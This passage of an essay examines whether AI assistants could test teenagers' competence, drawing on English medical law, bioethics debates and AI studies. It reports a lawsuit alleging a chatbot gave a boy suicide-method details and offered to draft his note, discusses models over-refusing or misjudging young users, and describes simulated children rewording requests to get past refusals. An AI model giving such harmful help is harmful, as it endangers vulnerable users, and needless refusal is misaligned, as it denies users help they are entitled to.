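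There is more research on models that judge what students understand. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, explains that older software estimated a student's mastery from her past answers, whereas a conversational tutor has to find the evidence in free-form language. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this, using real maths tutoring sessions. They selected 100 moments when a pupil had gone wrong and asked three recent models to say why, for example whether the pupil was unsure, had made a slip in a correct method, or had misunderstood the underlying idea.

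The models agreed moderately with the researchers' final verdicts, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.60. A newer model with the maximum reasoning effort did no better, reaching 0.59. Two trained researchers had also agreed with each other only at 0.59 before discussing their differences. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.76 to 0.78, because they made the same mistakes, so asking a second model to confirm a judgment would add less reassurance than it seems to.

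In their shared mistakes, all three models tended to conclude that the pupil had misunderstood the idea, even when the transcript could not support any diagnosis. The researchers decided that 21 of the 100 moments contained too little information, but each model classified only 9 or 10 that way. In one, the recording cut off a pupil halfway through a calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. If models treated a teenager's short or unfinished answers in the same way, they would wrongly refuse requests.

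Models do not always make this error. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* reports a study in which ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 108 early-career clinicians watched the full recordings. The two best models matched an expert panel on 72% of the items, outperforming 64% of the clinicians. The models were more likely than the clinicians to mark an item "not assessable", especially if it depended on seeing the patient. They overused this label, applying it more often than the clinicians even to items that the text could have settled. Results from other tasks conflict, so a developer would need to measure how a particular model handles missing evidence in this task.

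### Fluency, second languages and disability

Anyone assessing a written explanation has to separate how well the writer understands the subject from how well they write. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) tests AI scoring on this problem, using 116 explanations by ninth-grade pupils in Hamburg. The pupils explained why one astronaut cannot hear another shouting in space until their helmets touch. An expert had rated the physics and the language separately, ignoring spelling and punctuation. Eleven AI scoring methods, two of them based on OpenAI language models, then scored the physics.

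All eleven methods were more likely to score the physics too low when the language was weaker. For each point lost on a language scale from 0 to 4, the odds of this mistake were about 1.3 to 3.9 times higher, depending on the method, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Better language led to overestimation less consistently. A 15-year-old girl who knows what a treatment involves but explains it clumsily could therefore fail a test of understanding that a more articulate girl with the same knowledge would pass. Teachers show a similar bias, so a human assessor would not necessarily treat her more fairly.

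The evidence on second languages is mixed. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a study in which a model scored English essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. It was more lenient than human raters towards all four groups, especially the German speakers. This does not contradict the Hamburg results, because essay scores measure command of English more than understanding of a subject. But it does mean that a developer couldn't correct for a second language just by adding a few marks.

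There seems to be no comparable study of young people with disabilities. A teenager with dyslexia may write short answers that leave out much of what she knows. Software that predicts words or tidies sentences could make another teenager's answers look more thoughtful than they are. The girl in Mr Justice Cobb's adoption case had learning disabilities, yet she could repeat a simple explanation of foster care. If an assistant had explained foster care in long paragraphs and assessed her typed reply, the result might have reflected her reading ability more than her competence.

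### What the text hides

Text has some advantages for assessment. Allen and colleagues suggest that some children may find an AI tool less intimidating than a discussion in person, particularly on sensitive subjects. An assistant can also spend longer on the conversation than a busy doctor, and a user can come back with more questions. But the assistant may never learn several things that a doctor would want to know.

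An assistant may be unable to tell who is typing. Zhang and colleagues' system can distinguish a speaker from the people she mentions, but it assumes that the speaker stays the same. If an older sister takes the phone to answer the difficult questions, the transcript may show only that the answers have improved. Account details don't resolve this, because someone other than the account's owner may be using it.

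Pressure from other people is harder still to detect. Allen and colleagues recommend that a hospital system record hesitation, changes in how a patient responds, repeated questions about a particular risk and signs of external pressure. These records could help staff who will meet the patient and can follow up, but they are ambiguous on their own. A ten-minute pause, for example, might mean that a girl is frightened or that she is having dinner. A doctor can ask her boyfriend to leave the room before asking whether anyone is pushing her towards a decision. An assistant can ask the same question, but she may not be able to answer honestly if he is reading the screen.

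A user may also copy answers from elsewhere. The physics system never accuses a student of copying, because its designers recognise that a transcript cannot prove it. Asking the user to put an answer in plainer words may expose copying, but less reliably now that another chatbot can rewrite the answer in the style of a 15-year-old. Some of the young people Loades and colleagues interviewed chose correct answers but could not explain them aloud, a gap that a typed conversation might not reveal because the user could copy the explanation too.

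An assistant also knows little about a user's home. Lord Templeman objected that a doctor hears only the girl's account of her parents. An assistant is in a worse position, because it has no medical records, no colleagues who know the family and no way to check whether she would be safe if her parents found out. Several of Lord Fraser's conditions depend on the girl's circumstances at home. She could show all four abilities without giving the assistant enough information to judge whether leaving her parents out was in her best interests.

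Finally, one conversation shows a user at one moment. The patient in *Re R* was lucid on some days and psychotic on others, and a transcript from a lucid day would have been misleading. Healthy teenagers can change their minds too. An assistant could look for the kind of stability that Mrs Justice Theis found in S's wishes by asking again a few days later, but only if the user returned and the service had kept the earlier answers.

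Cohn and colleagues found that even transcripts of recorded tutoring left out tone of voice, gestures, written work and what was on the screen. They suggest that some of the disagreement between assessors may come from this missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. Better models could improve the reasoning, but they would still lack any evidence that was not in the conversation.

### The privacy cost

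Estimating age already involves drawing private conclusions from remarks that a user made for another purpose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risks to privacy and of misuse. They say that nobody should use the system's output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and that people in uncertain cases should have access to human review and appeal. The system's first step limits unnecessary profiling by deciding whether to estimate age at all, but in a separate test on 192 requests, about 18% of its decisions to estimate age were unjustified, and it missed about 14% of the requests that called for an estimate.

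An assistant would need much more personal information to judge competence. It would have to know about the headaches of the girl who wants the pill to find out whether she understands how the risk of stroke applies to her. It would also have to ask about her relationship with her parents and the emotional effects of having sex to apply Lord Scarman's full test. Someone who only wanted to know how the pill works might reasonably refuse to discuss these things with a company's product, and refusing would not show that she lacked understanding.

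If a service keeps the answers, a parent, a hacker or a court might also obtain them later. Some teenagers might stop asking if they expected this, as some stayed away from clinics in 1985. The service could reduce the risk by deleting the assessment when the conversation ends. But it would then have no earlier answers to help it check whether a teenager's decision was stable, and a teenager it had wrongly refused would lose the evidence she needed to appeal.

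## How would an individual test work in an assistant, and how often would it err?

No company has published a procedure by which an assistant could assess a young user's competence, so the one below is only an illustration. It takes most of its steps from English medical law and assumes that the service already believes the user is a minor:

1. Identify the decision, and check that competence matters to it. If an adult would get the same answer, or if any teenager would get the answer she wants, the assistant just gives it.
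2. Choose a starting presumption. The assistant presumes that a user of 16 or 17 is competent unless something she writes casts doubt on it. It presumes nothing about a younger user.
3. Disclose what matters: what the choice involves, its likely results, its risks, and the alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. Ask for teach-back of the main points, and then for her reasons.
5. Encourage her to involve an adult she trusts.
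6. Act on her decision, act with added guidance, or decline.
7. Apply the result to this decision only.

Disclosing only what matters follows Mr Justice Cobb, and the encouragement to involve an adult comes from Lord Fraser's conditions. *When can the Child Speak for Herself?* explains that the limit to one decision is part of the *Gillick* test itself.

An assistant can act and add guidance, so it has more options than a doctor deciding whether to write a prescription. If the assistant declines, it should tell the user why and offer her a way to reach a human reviewer, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for uncertain age estimates.

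### A request for full solutions

Suppose a 15-year-old is using a maths tutor that gives hints, and she asks for full solutions to tonight's ten problems instead. The tutor may give only hints to students of every age because practice helps them learn. Her competence would then be irrelevant, because an adult student couldn't get full solutions either. If the problems count towards a grade, the objection is to cheating, which applies to adults too.

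Competence could matter if the service gave full solutions to adults and only hints to teenagers, but a test would hardly be worth the trouble. If a teenager who asks for solutions to ten problems underestimates the value of practice, she will learn less from them, but she can try ten others tomorrow. Questioning her about this could take longer than solving one of the problems, and she might well go to another chatbot. The assistant can tell her in one sentence that she will probably remember more if she tries first, and then give her the solutions.

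An assistant that skips the test has not established that the girl is competent. Schöne-Seifert (2017) warns in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence* that undemanding standards for low-risk decisions can lead doctors to credit severely disturbed patients with an autonomy they lack. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it recorded the girl as competent because her request was harmless, and it might rely on that record when she later asked about something dangerous.

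The risk would be greater if she asked for solutions every night for a term. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which compared how ten models treat teenage and adult personas, covers this risk under "cognitive offloading", or leaving one's thinking to a machine. The models showed slightly more of the helpful behaviours in this category overall with teenagers than with adults, but they did less to support independent reasoning. An AI tutor could reduce the risk without assessing her competence, by pointing out the pattern and suggesting that she try the first three problems alone.

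### A request about stopping an inhaler

Suppose the same girl has asthma and uses a steroid inhaler twice a day to prevent attacks. She has felt well for months, and the inhaler makes her hoarse, which matters because she sings in a choir. She tells a general-purpose assistant that she has decided to stop using it and doesn't want her mother to know, and she asks for help planning how to stop.

Questions about how the inhaler works need no test, because any teenager should get the answers. The plan does need one if the service would discuss it fully with an adult but would only tell a teenager to see a doctor. At 15 she is not presumed competent, so the assistant has to find out what she understands.

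The assistant first explains that she may feel well because the inhaler is working, that symptoms can return some time after she stops, and that a severe attack can kill. It adds that a spacer or a different inhaler might help with the hoarseness, so she may be able to keep singing without stopping treatment. Then it asks her to explain this back and to say why she wants to stop.

She might reply that she could get worse again after a few weeks, would still need her reliever inhaler with her, and would try a different preventer first if the nurse agreed. This shows that she understands the risk, applies it to herself and can compare the options. If she instead replies that the inhaler is for when she gets wheezy and she doesn't get wheezy any more, she has confused the inhaler that prevents attacks with the one that relieves them. The assistant should explain the difference another way and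 ask a new question before drawing any conclusion.

Whatever her answers, the assistant should encourage her to tell her mother or, failing that, the asthma nurse. If she refuses, two of Lord Fraser's conditions still matter: whether she will go ahead anyway, and whether her health will suffer without advice. A girl who is going to stop regardless is safer if she knows the warning signs of an attack, so the assistant should tell her what they are and when to call an ambulance, even if it declines to help with the plan. If she has shown that she understands, it can discuss stopping as openly as it would with an adult and help her prepare questions for the nurse.

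This result is close to what some teenagers want. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of how adolescents imagine using AI to manage their health, participants wanted a variety of options and expected to lead the investigation. But when they were making sense of symptoms or deciding whether to see a doctor, they thought AI should only guide and refer them.

Current models would have to improve at disclosure to follow the procedure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* found that models acknowledged legitimate trade-offs or asked about the user's circumstances 6.7 percentage points less often with teenage personas than with adult ones. If the assistant never asks why the girl wants to stop, it won't learn about the choir or suggest a different inhaler.

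### Should a riskier decision need a higher standard?

The procedure does not settle how good the girl's explanation has to be. Many ethicists think that this should depend on the risk. In 1985 the ethicist James Drane proposed three standards, which Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, set out and criticise. The last column applies each standard to the girl with asthma:

| Medical situation | What the patient must show | Example |
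|---|---|---|
| The treatment is safe and beneficial, with few alternatives | She is aware of her situation and agrees | She wants to keep using her inhaler |
| The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment carries some danger, or there are real alternatives | She understands the risks and outcomes of the options and decides on that basis | She wants to switch to a different inhaler |
| Her choice is dangerous and seems irrational to professionals and the public | Her reasons connect the medical facts to her own values and are not purely private | She wants to stop all preventive treatment soon after a severe attack |

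The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view. They would require only minimal competence when the patient's choice seems much better for her than the alternatives, and the highest level when it seems much worse. They reasoned that a competence test has to balance a patient's well-being against her right to decide, so it should become stricter as the expected harm increases. In 1992, the English judge Lord Donaldson made the same point: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required" (quoted in Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, *Risk and Capacity*, 2024).

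On this view, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accepted that result, but the philosopher Mark Wicclair found it odd because both choices depend on the same information, which is much the same objection critics make to the English asymmetry. The girl with asthma would have the same abilities whether she chose to keep her inhaler or give it up, yet this view could call her competent only to keep it. The view goes further than the English rule on refusal, which lets a judge overrule a minor while accepting that she is competent.

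Culver and Gert add that, on Drane's scale, competence would change whenever the danger did. They imagine a depressed doctor who fully understands his own illness and refuses treatment. When the illness becomes life-threatening, he must also give acceptable reasons, and he becomes incompetent if he offers none, although nothing about his mind has changed. Something similar can happen in hospitals. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing problem whom one assessor judged unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist explained that some foods posed less risk of choking than staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The therapist's information was about the food rather than her mind, though other things may also have changed between the two assessments.

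An assistant would be especially prone to this problem, because a company could revise a model's risk estimate overnight. The same explanation from the same girl would then pass one day and fail the next. The company's values would also affect the result. The legal scholar Elyn Saks, whom Shipsides and colleagues quote, asked about variable standards, "who is to define harm?" A company that considers a lost singing voice trivial will see more harm in stopping the inhaler than a singer would.

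Defenders of variable standards have several replies. Wilks's *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (*Bioethics*, 1997) argues that Wicclair's puzzle is not a genuine problem. Wilks later compared a patient to an acrobat of middling skill who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. The comparison fails, as Pugh explains in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (2024), because staying safe is part of being a competent tightrope walker, whereas people can make decisions autonomously and still choose something that harms them.

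A better reply, which Pugh defends, is to keep the standard fixed and ask for better evidence when a decision is dangerous. Pugh separates the abilities a patient has from the test used to detect them. Raising the pass mark for dangerous decisions reduces wrong passes only by increasing wrong refusals, and both mistakes can become more serious as the stakes rise. A more thorough assessment of the same abilities should reduce both. Pugh would not use one for every decision, because thorough assessments take time and can distress patients or damage their trust in themselves. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also argues that risk should affect the evidence required, but bases this on the presumption that patients have capacity and on what a reasonable person would choose.

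Wilks objected that checking a standard less carefully amounts to lowering it, just as setting an easier exam makes it easier to get a good grade. Pugh replies that someone who passes an easy exam without having learned the material still hasn't learned it. The pass is a mistake, and the teacher can recognise it as one only by having a separate idea of what learning the material means. This reply seems right, and it matters for an assistant because nobody could count wrong passes if competence meant only passing the test.

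Experts remain divided on whether riskier decisions should require a higher standard of competence. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications and found that 22 supported raising the standard itself with the risk, 12 supported only requiring more evidence or confidence, and seven accepted neither. Part of the dispute is about definitions. All nine publications that treated competence as purely a matter of a person's abilities rejected a variable standard, while 16 of the 17 that allowed outside factors such as risk to count accepted one. Fogal and Schwan (2023) think the usual approach to capacity has deeper problems that such adjustments can't solve.

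Culver and Gert prefer not to decide the hardest cases by competence. They would overrule a patient's refusal that leads to death or serious permanent injury if it benefits nobody and the patient has no adequate reason for it, while admitting that the patient may be competent. An assistant could be equally honest by telling the girl that it won't help her stop the inhaler because the danger is too great, instead of implying that she has failed to understand.

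For most decisions, it seems best for an assistant to keep a fixed standard and require more evidence when the stakes are higher. This resembles Justice Abella's closer scrutiny of maturity in *A.C. v. Manitoba*. Shipsides and colleagues argue that English law on adults' capacity likewise keeps the standard constant but lets assessors invest more time, staff and expertise when the risk is high. In a chat, an assistant can ask more questions, but it can't get the better evidence Pugh describes, such as a specialist's opinion, a conversation with a relative or psychometric tests. When a decision is dangerous enough to need such evidence, the assistant will usually have to refer the user to someone who can get it.

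### How often would the test be wrong?

Nobody has measured how often an assistant would misjudge young users' competence, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 users aged 13 to 17 each ask for help with the same kind of decision, and that 600 are competent to make it. Those 600 are 340 of the 400 users aged 16 or 17 and 260 of the 600 aged 13 to 15. Suppose also that a test passes 80% of the competent users and 30% of the others.

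These rates would make the test roughly as good at separating the two groups as the interview that Hein and colleagues studied, so they are not pessimistic. In the small study by Loades and colleagues, a third of the participants who could not fully explain the research still passed the quiz.

If everyone takes the test, it wrongly passes 120 of the 400 users who lack competence (30%) and wrongly refuses 120 of the 600 who have it (20%). An age rule at 16 instead passes the 60 older users who lack competence and refuses the 260 younger users who have it. The age rule makes more mistakes in total, 320 compared with 240, but half as many wrong passes.

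Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *w* be the number of wrong refusals that would be as bad as one wrong pass. The total cost of a rule is then *w* times its wrong passes, plus its wrong refusals. The test and the age rule cost the same when

120*w* + 120 = 60*w* + 260,

which gives *w* = 140/60, or about 2.3. The age rule does better if a wrong pass is worse than that.

A service could also combine the age rule with the test by presuming competence at 16 and testing only younger users. All 60 older users who lack competence would pass, along with 30% of the 340 younger ones, for a total of 162 wrong passes. The service would wrongly refuse a fifth of the 260 competent younger users, or 52 people. This combination makes the fewest mistakes in total, but the age rule alone does better once *w* exceeds about 2.0.

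The table adds the two simplest policies, helping everyone and helping nobody, and shows when each of the five has the lowest cost:

| Policy | Wrong passes | Wrong refusals | Cheapest when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 400 | 0 | Below 0.2 |
| Presume competence at 16, test younger users | 162 | 52 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Test everyone | 120 | 120 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Age rule at 16 | 60 | 260 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
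| Help nobody under 18 | 0 | 600 | Above 5.7 |

The request for maths solutions probably belongs in the top row, because giving solutions to a student who underestimates practice does very little harm. The calculation also leaves out the time and annoyance of the test, and counting them would strengthen the case for helping everyone. At the other extreme, if a wrong pass could be fatal and a wrong refusal would only be inconvenient, the service should help nobody under 18, including the few who understand the decision well.

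It is harder to choose *w* for the inhaler case. A wrong pass could encourage a girl to stop using her inhaler when she doesn't realise that she might have an attack, and a wrong refusal could leave a competent girl to stop on her own without advice. A dangerous subject doesn't necessarily make *w* high, because the danger can make both errors worse. The service can reduce the harm from both by giving everyone the emergency advice, without assessing anyone.

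A good answer from a 14-year-old is also weaker evidence of competence than the same answer from a 17-year-old, even if the test passes the same share of competent users, and the same share of others, in both age groups. Among those aged 16 or 17, it passes 272 competent users and 18 others, so about 6% of its passes are wrong. Among younger users, it passes 208 competent users and 102 others, so about a third are wrong. This gives some support to presumptions that change with age, such as Tennessee's rule of sevens, but it does not show that they should change at 14 or 16.

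The calculation also assumes that the service recognises every minor. Zhang and colleagues' system missed about one minor in ten. If the service missed a tenth of each group and treated them as adults, 100 users would skip the test. Wrong passes would rise from 120 to 148, and wrong refusals would fall to 108.

### What retries do to the errors

Suppose that everyone who fails the full test gets one more attempt, as Loades and colleagues suggest for their quiz, and that the second result is independent of the first. A competent user is then wrongly refused only if she fails twice, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). A user who lacks competence has a 49% chance of failing twice (0.7 × 0.7), and so a 51% chance of passing. The retry cuts wrong refusals from 120 to 24 but raises wrong passes from 120 to 204.

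The service could use extra attempts differently. It could require everyone to pass twice, or give everyone three assessments and go with the majority:

| Rule for passing | Wrong passes | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one assessment | 120 | 120 |
| Pass either of two | 204 | 24 |
| Pass both of two | 36 | 216 |
| Pass at least two of three | 86 | 62 |

Allowing a retry after failure works like lowering the pass mark, and requiring two passes works like raising it. Requiring two passes produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than the age rule at 16, so the break-even of 2.3 applies only to a single attempt. Taking the majority result of three assessments is closest to what Pugh recommends, because it uses more evidence without favouring either result. It also makes both kinds of mistake less common.

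These improvements depend on the assessments being independent, which they often wouldn't be. A competent girl who fails because dyslexia makes her answers short will probably fail again for the same reason. A second model may well repeat the first one's mistake, as in the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues. A service could get more independent evidence by changing the format, for example by letting her speak her answer or asking about a concrete situation.

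Users also learn from failing. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, simulated children rephrase a request in softer words, claim a parent's permission or present it as homework. A teenager who failed the inhaler test could likewise come back with a better story or a reworded version of the assistant's own explanation. But she might instead have understood the explanation, in which case the assistant was right to refuse her at first and is right to pass her now. Counting her among the 204 wrong passes would then overstate the harm of the retry. Asking about a different situation, such as what she would do if she woke up wheezing a month after stopping, would help to distinguish learning from repetition.

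Limits on retries work only if the service remembers earlier attempts. If a user can start a new chat each time, and the attempts are independent, someone who lacks competence has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. To prevent this, the service would have to record that she had failed, and for which decision, even though she may have asked the assistant because she wanted nobody to know.

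## Do the reasons behind the legal test hold for an assistant?

Even if a company could accurately test a teenager's understanding, it would have to explain why that understanding should change the help she gets. The reasons that persuaded the judges in *Gillick* concerned the purpose of parental rights, a doctor's need for consent, professional discipline and the fear that girls would avoid clinics. Some of these reasons apply to an assistant much better than others.

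### A test that critics have rejected for online services

Few sources argue directly for or against a *Gillick*-style test for AI. Allen and colleagues raise the idea for hospitals but leave the assessment to clinicians. Pearce and Buck's *Balancing the autonomy and protection of children* (2024) comes closest to rejecting the test. It is about organisations that hold children's personal data. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells these organisations that a child may exercise rights over her data, such as having it erased, if she is competent. Neither the ICO nor the legislation defines competence, and some local councils have borrowed the *Gillick* test.

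Pearce and Buck object that Lord Scarman's test requires full understanding. Even adults rarely have a full understanding of what online services do with personal data, so in many cases no child could pass. This is a fair criticism of Scarman's wording, but most of it doesn't apply to a test like Mr Justice Cobb's, which requires an understanding of only the salient facts.

They also argue that understanding a risk is different from being able to bear it. In their example, a girl lets a research project analyse her genes and later learns that she has a raised risk of a severe degenerative disease. She knew the risks when she agreed, but the news may still damage her mental health. They accept that this is an objection to *Gillick* in general, and it would also apply to plenty of adults. But it gives a reason to consider a young person's circumstances as well as her understanding, as Lord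 Fraser did.

They object on practical grounds that assessments take time, are difficult even for expert clinicians, and would be "hugely impractical" for a service that never meets the child. Time is less of a problem for an assistant, but the other difficulties remain. The worry about inequality applies more fully. Pearce and Buck expect assessments to disadvantage children with learning difficulties or less access to education, and the AI scoring methods in the Hamburg study tended to underrate pupils who wrote badly.

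As an alternative, they consider standard levels of competence, so that a younger child could agree to low-risk uses of her data and an older one to riskier uses. But they concede that such levels would be arbitrary, because children develop at different speeds, and that *Gillick* does not have this fault. The regulator, the ICO, also still calls for individual judgment. Its guidance *Capacity of children and young people*, under review after a 2025 change in the law, tells organisations to consider a child's capacity when they decide whether to share data.

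### Whose authority gives way?

In a passage the Medical Defence Union quotes, Lord Scarman wrote that the parental right "yields to the child's right" to decide. The decision passed from one family member to another, and the doctor could still decline. An assistant that defers to a teenager may be overriding a parent's settings, a company's policy or only its own judgment.

Suppose a mother has blocked ChatGPT after ten at night, and her 15-year-old son asks the assistant to lift the block so that he can finish an essay. The argument for deferring to him is that her control, like any parental right, should shrink as he matures. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (Park, Akter et al., 2025) argues that restrictive controls reduce teenagers' autonomy and damage trust within families. It adds that some teenagers, such as those in foster care, often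 have no parent actively involved in their online safety, so a system that depends on parents leaves them out.

On the other side, the boy may fully understand why he needs sleep, but the block is one of his mother's household rules, and *Gillick* did not end parents' say over those. If parents learned that a persuasive teenager could get round the settings, many would probably forbid the service. It seems better for the assistant to help him make his case to his mother. Park and colleagues describe an app that lets parents and teenagers see and comment on each other's apps. In a study of 19 parent–teenager pairs, both groups valued this, although the parents were uneasy about giving up control and the teenagers felt it was not their place to supervise their parents.

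More often, no parent has made a decision, and the obstacle is a company's rule for teenagers. The company is then in the doctor's position, and *Gillick* gives a teenager no claim against a company that declines to help.

An argument for deference therefore has to start from the company's reasons. If it fully discusses stopping an inhaler with adults, and refuses teenagers only because they may not understand the danger, that reason doesn't apply to a girl who has shown that she understands it. Justice Binnie made much the same argument against the Canadian statute in *A.C.* The company can resist this argument if it has other reasons, for example that teenagers who reason well in a calm conversation may act differently under pressure, or that the law restricts what it may offer to minors. But it should state those reasons, because if it justifies the policy only by teenagers' poor understanding,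 a teenager can reply that she does understand.

Deference needs the least justification where no rule applies and the assistant would otherwise steer the user by its own judgment. If a 16-year-old has compared two suitable inhalers and prefers the one the assistant would have ranked second, the assistant overrides nobody by going along with her. If it is cautious because of something she has missed, it can tell her what that is and still help with her choice.

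### What is left to consent to?

On the simplest view, the analogy fails here because an assistant that explains the contraceptive pill doesn't touch anyone. A teenager who asks a question has already agreed to receive an answer, so the only issue is whether answering is wise. Requiring competence before giving information would also be backwards, because people become competent to make a decision partly by learning about it.

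The line between information and treatment is less clear in *Gillick*, where Mrs Gillick objected to advice as well as treatment and Lord Fraser's conditions cover both. This may be because contraceptive advice from a clinic was often a step towards a prescription. Similarly, a plan for stopping an inhaler is only information, but it is closer to a medical decision than an explanation of how inhalers work is.

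An assistant can also act for a user. If it has access to a girl's accounts, it could cancel her repeat prescription or write to the school nurse. It would need her permission, and it would matter whether she understood what she was agreeing to, much as it does when a doctor asks for her consent.

When an online service in Britain relies on consent to process personal data, the law uses an age rule. A child can consent from the age of 13, and someone with parental responsibility must consent for a younger child. Pearce and Buck note that the ICO also expects the organisation to consider whether the child understands the implications. A service that wanted to ask a 14-year-old about her health and family to assess her competence might therefore have to judge first whether she was competent to agree to the assessment.

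Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026) argues that a child cannot meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the faculties she would use to give consent as an adult. Parents, teachers and friends also shape those faculties without asking her permission. But an assistant that a child consults every day could influence what she wants and then assess whether she has decided competently. A test of what she understands about one treatment would not detect that influence.

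Allen and colleagues note that a doctor may try to persuade a patient to accept treatment, but the appointment ends, whereas a language model could keep asking indefinitely. They think repeated prompts after a young person with capacity has refused would probably amount to coercion. Encouragement to involve a parent could become coercive in the same way if the assistant added it to every reply.

### What could replace the profession?

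Lord Scarman trusted doctors partly because their profession could punish them, and an assistant has no licence to lose. However, the company behind an assistant could allow scrutiny that medicine lacks. An assistant's assessment can leave a full transcript, while a doctor's may leave only a short note. An auditor could also run the same request a thousand times, changing only the user's spelling or first language, to find out whether the model judges articulate teenagers competent more often.

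Appeals would be of limited help because they would mostly reveal wrong refusals. A competent girl whom the assistant refuses has a reason to ask for human review, but a girl who passes without understanding has got what she wanted and won't complain. A company that learned only from appeals would therefore make the test easier. To find the wrong passes, someone would have to read a random sample of transcripts and probably contact some users later, which would intrude further on their privacy.

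Human review could also come before anyone relies on the result. Allen and colleagues want a clinician to review every consent conversation between a patient and a model. That could work in a hospital, where the patient already has a doctor. Users of a general-purpose assistant have no assigned clinician, so a company could realistically offer such review only for the most serious decisions.

Courts may supply some of the discipline. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes American lawsuits that test whether chatbot companies are liable for harm to young users under product liability, negligence, consumer protection or privacy law. One complaint alleges that a boy named Adam first used a chatbot for homework and later discussed emotional difficulties with it. The chatbot allegedly did not direct him to support, gave him technical information about suicide methods and offered to draft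 his suicide note.

The prospect of such claims should make companies careful, but mainly about wrongly judging that a teenager understands. Without the good-faith protection that *Belcher* gave doctors, a company risks much more by helping a teenager who lacks understanding than by refusing one who has it, so its lawyers would probably prefer an age rule.

But companies also have a financial reason not to refuse teenagers, who may take their questions, and later their subscriptions, to a competitor. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* proposes the term "intimacy capitalism" for analysing how firms make money from people's intimate relationships with software and may exploit them. A company in that business would profit from finding teenagers competent to have long emotional conversations, where any harm is gradual and hard to prove. It might find very few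 of them competent to discuss medicines, where one bad answer could lead to a lawsuit.

Neither tendency has anything to do with what the teenagers understand, and the company would write the test, set the pass mark and hold the results. Scarman's argument would carry over only if an outside body saw the transcripts, published how often the test made each mistake, and could penalise the company for both.

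### Where would young people go instead?

Recent survey evidence parallels the fall in clinic visits in 1985. *Adolescent consent and Generation Alpha* (Fazel, Soneson and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 20,844 secondary school pupils in England to a 2023 survey. Of these pupils, 2,792 had wanted mental health support but had not obtained it. In that group, 50.3% said one reason was that they did not want their parents to know, as did 62.0% of those who had harmed themselves. Pupils with poor relationships at home had about three and a half times the odds of giving this reason.

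Just as many pupils (50.3%) worried that nobody would take them seriously as cited concerns about their parents, and 43.8% thought getting help was too much hassle. Pupils could choose several reasons, so the survey can't show how many would have sought help if they had been sure of confidentiality. But it suggests that the department's old worry still applies, especially to young people whose home life is part of the problem.

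Some young people already use AI instead of asking an adult. *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s* (Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues) describes work with advisers aged 16 to 24 on the risks of AI. Many said they turned to AI because it felt less risky than asking a teacher, parent or clinician. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. When an assistant refuses to help and suggests a trusted adult, the user may therefore have already decided against asking one.

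No study seems to have tracked where young people go after an assistant refuses them. They might try another chatbot, a search engine or a friend, or see the nurse after all. A girl who avoided the clinic in 1985 could not easily get the pill elsewhere, whereas a teenager today can ask another chatbot within a minute. A refusal therefore does her less harm than it would have then, but it also protects her less, particularly if the other chatbot's answers are less careful.

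The survey supports confidentiality more directly than it supports deference. These pupils were afraid that their parents would find out, not that a professional would refuse their request. An assistant could keep a conversation private and still give a teenager a more cautious answer than it would give an adult. If it deferred to her but alerted her parents, it would put off the pupils Fazel and colleagues describe.

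A competence test might put them off too. Fazel and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in mental health care. To get support, a young person typically has to have her capacity assessed, but the assessment is not necessarily confidential unless she passes. An assistant could avoid this by telling users at the start exactly what would trigger an alert. Fazel and colleagues also suggest letting young people choose a trusted adult, who need not be a parent, for staff to contact when they have to tell somebody. If teenagers' accounts worked the same way, an alert about a girl who is afraid of her father could go to her aunt.

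### Adults who would fail

An adult who thinks a preventive inhaler is only for wheezing can get help with a plan to stop using it, while a 15-year-old with the same misunderstanding would fail the test. This looks unfair if understanding is what matters. The law's answer is that the burden of proof differs. As *Children and bioethics* explains, the law presumes that adults are competent, so anyone who says otherwise must prove it, but it presumes that children are not.

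There are good reasons to presume that adults have capacity. Most adults can make most of their own decisions, so the presumption is seldom wrong, and nobody has parental responsibility for an adult who fails a capacity test. Routine testing would also give officials and companies dangerous power over people whose choices they dislike. And an age limit, unlike a rule based on sex or race, treats people alike over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough reaches it.

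None of this shows that 18 is the right age, or that one age should apply to everything. Pearce and Buck note that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires respect for children's evolving capacities, which fits a gradual approach better than a single age limit. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would allow only adults to use chatbots that simulate romantic or sexual relationships. Reinecke and colleagues call the limit a reasonable step but find it puzzling, because a 17-year-old who may legally have sex could not role-play a romance with a chatbot. They suspect that the government is treating these chatbots like pornography, and want it to explain the evidence behind the limit. Otherwise, they argue, it risks showing concern without targeting harm, and treating young people as "objects of protection".

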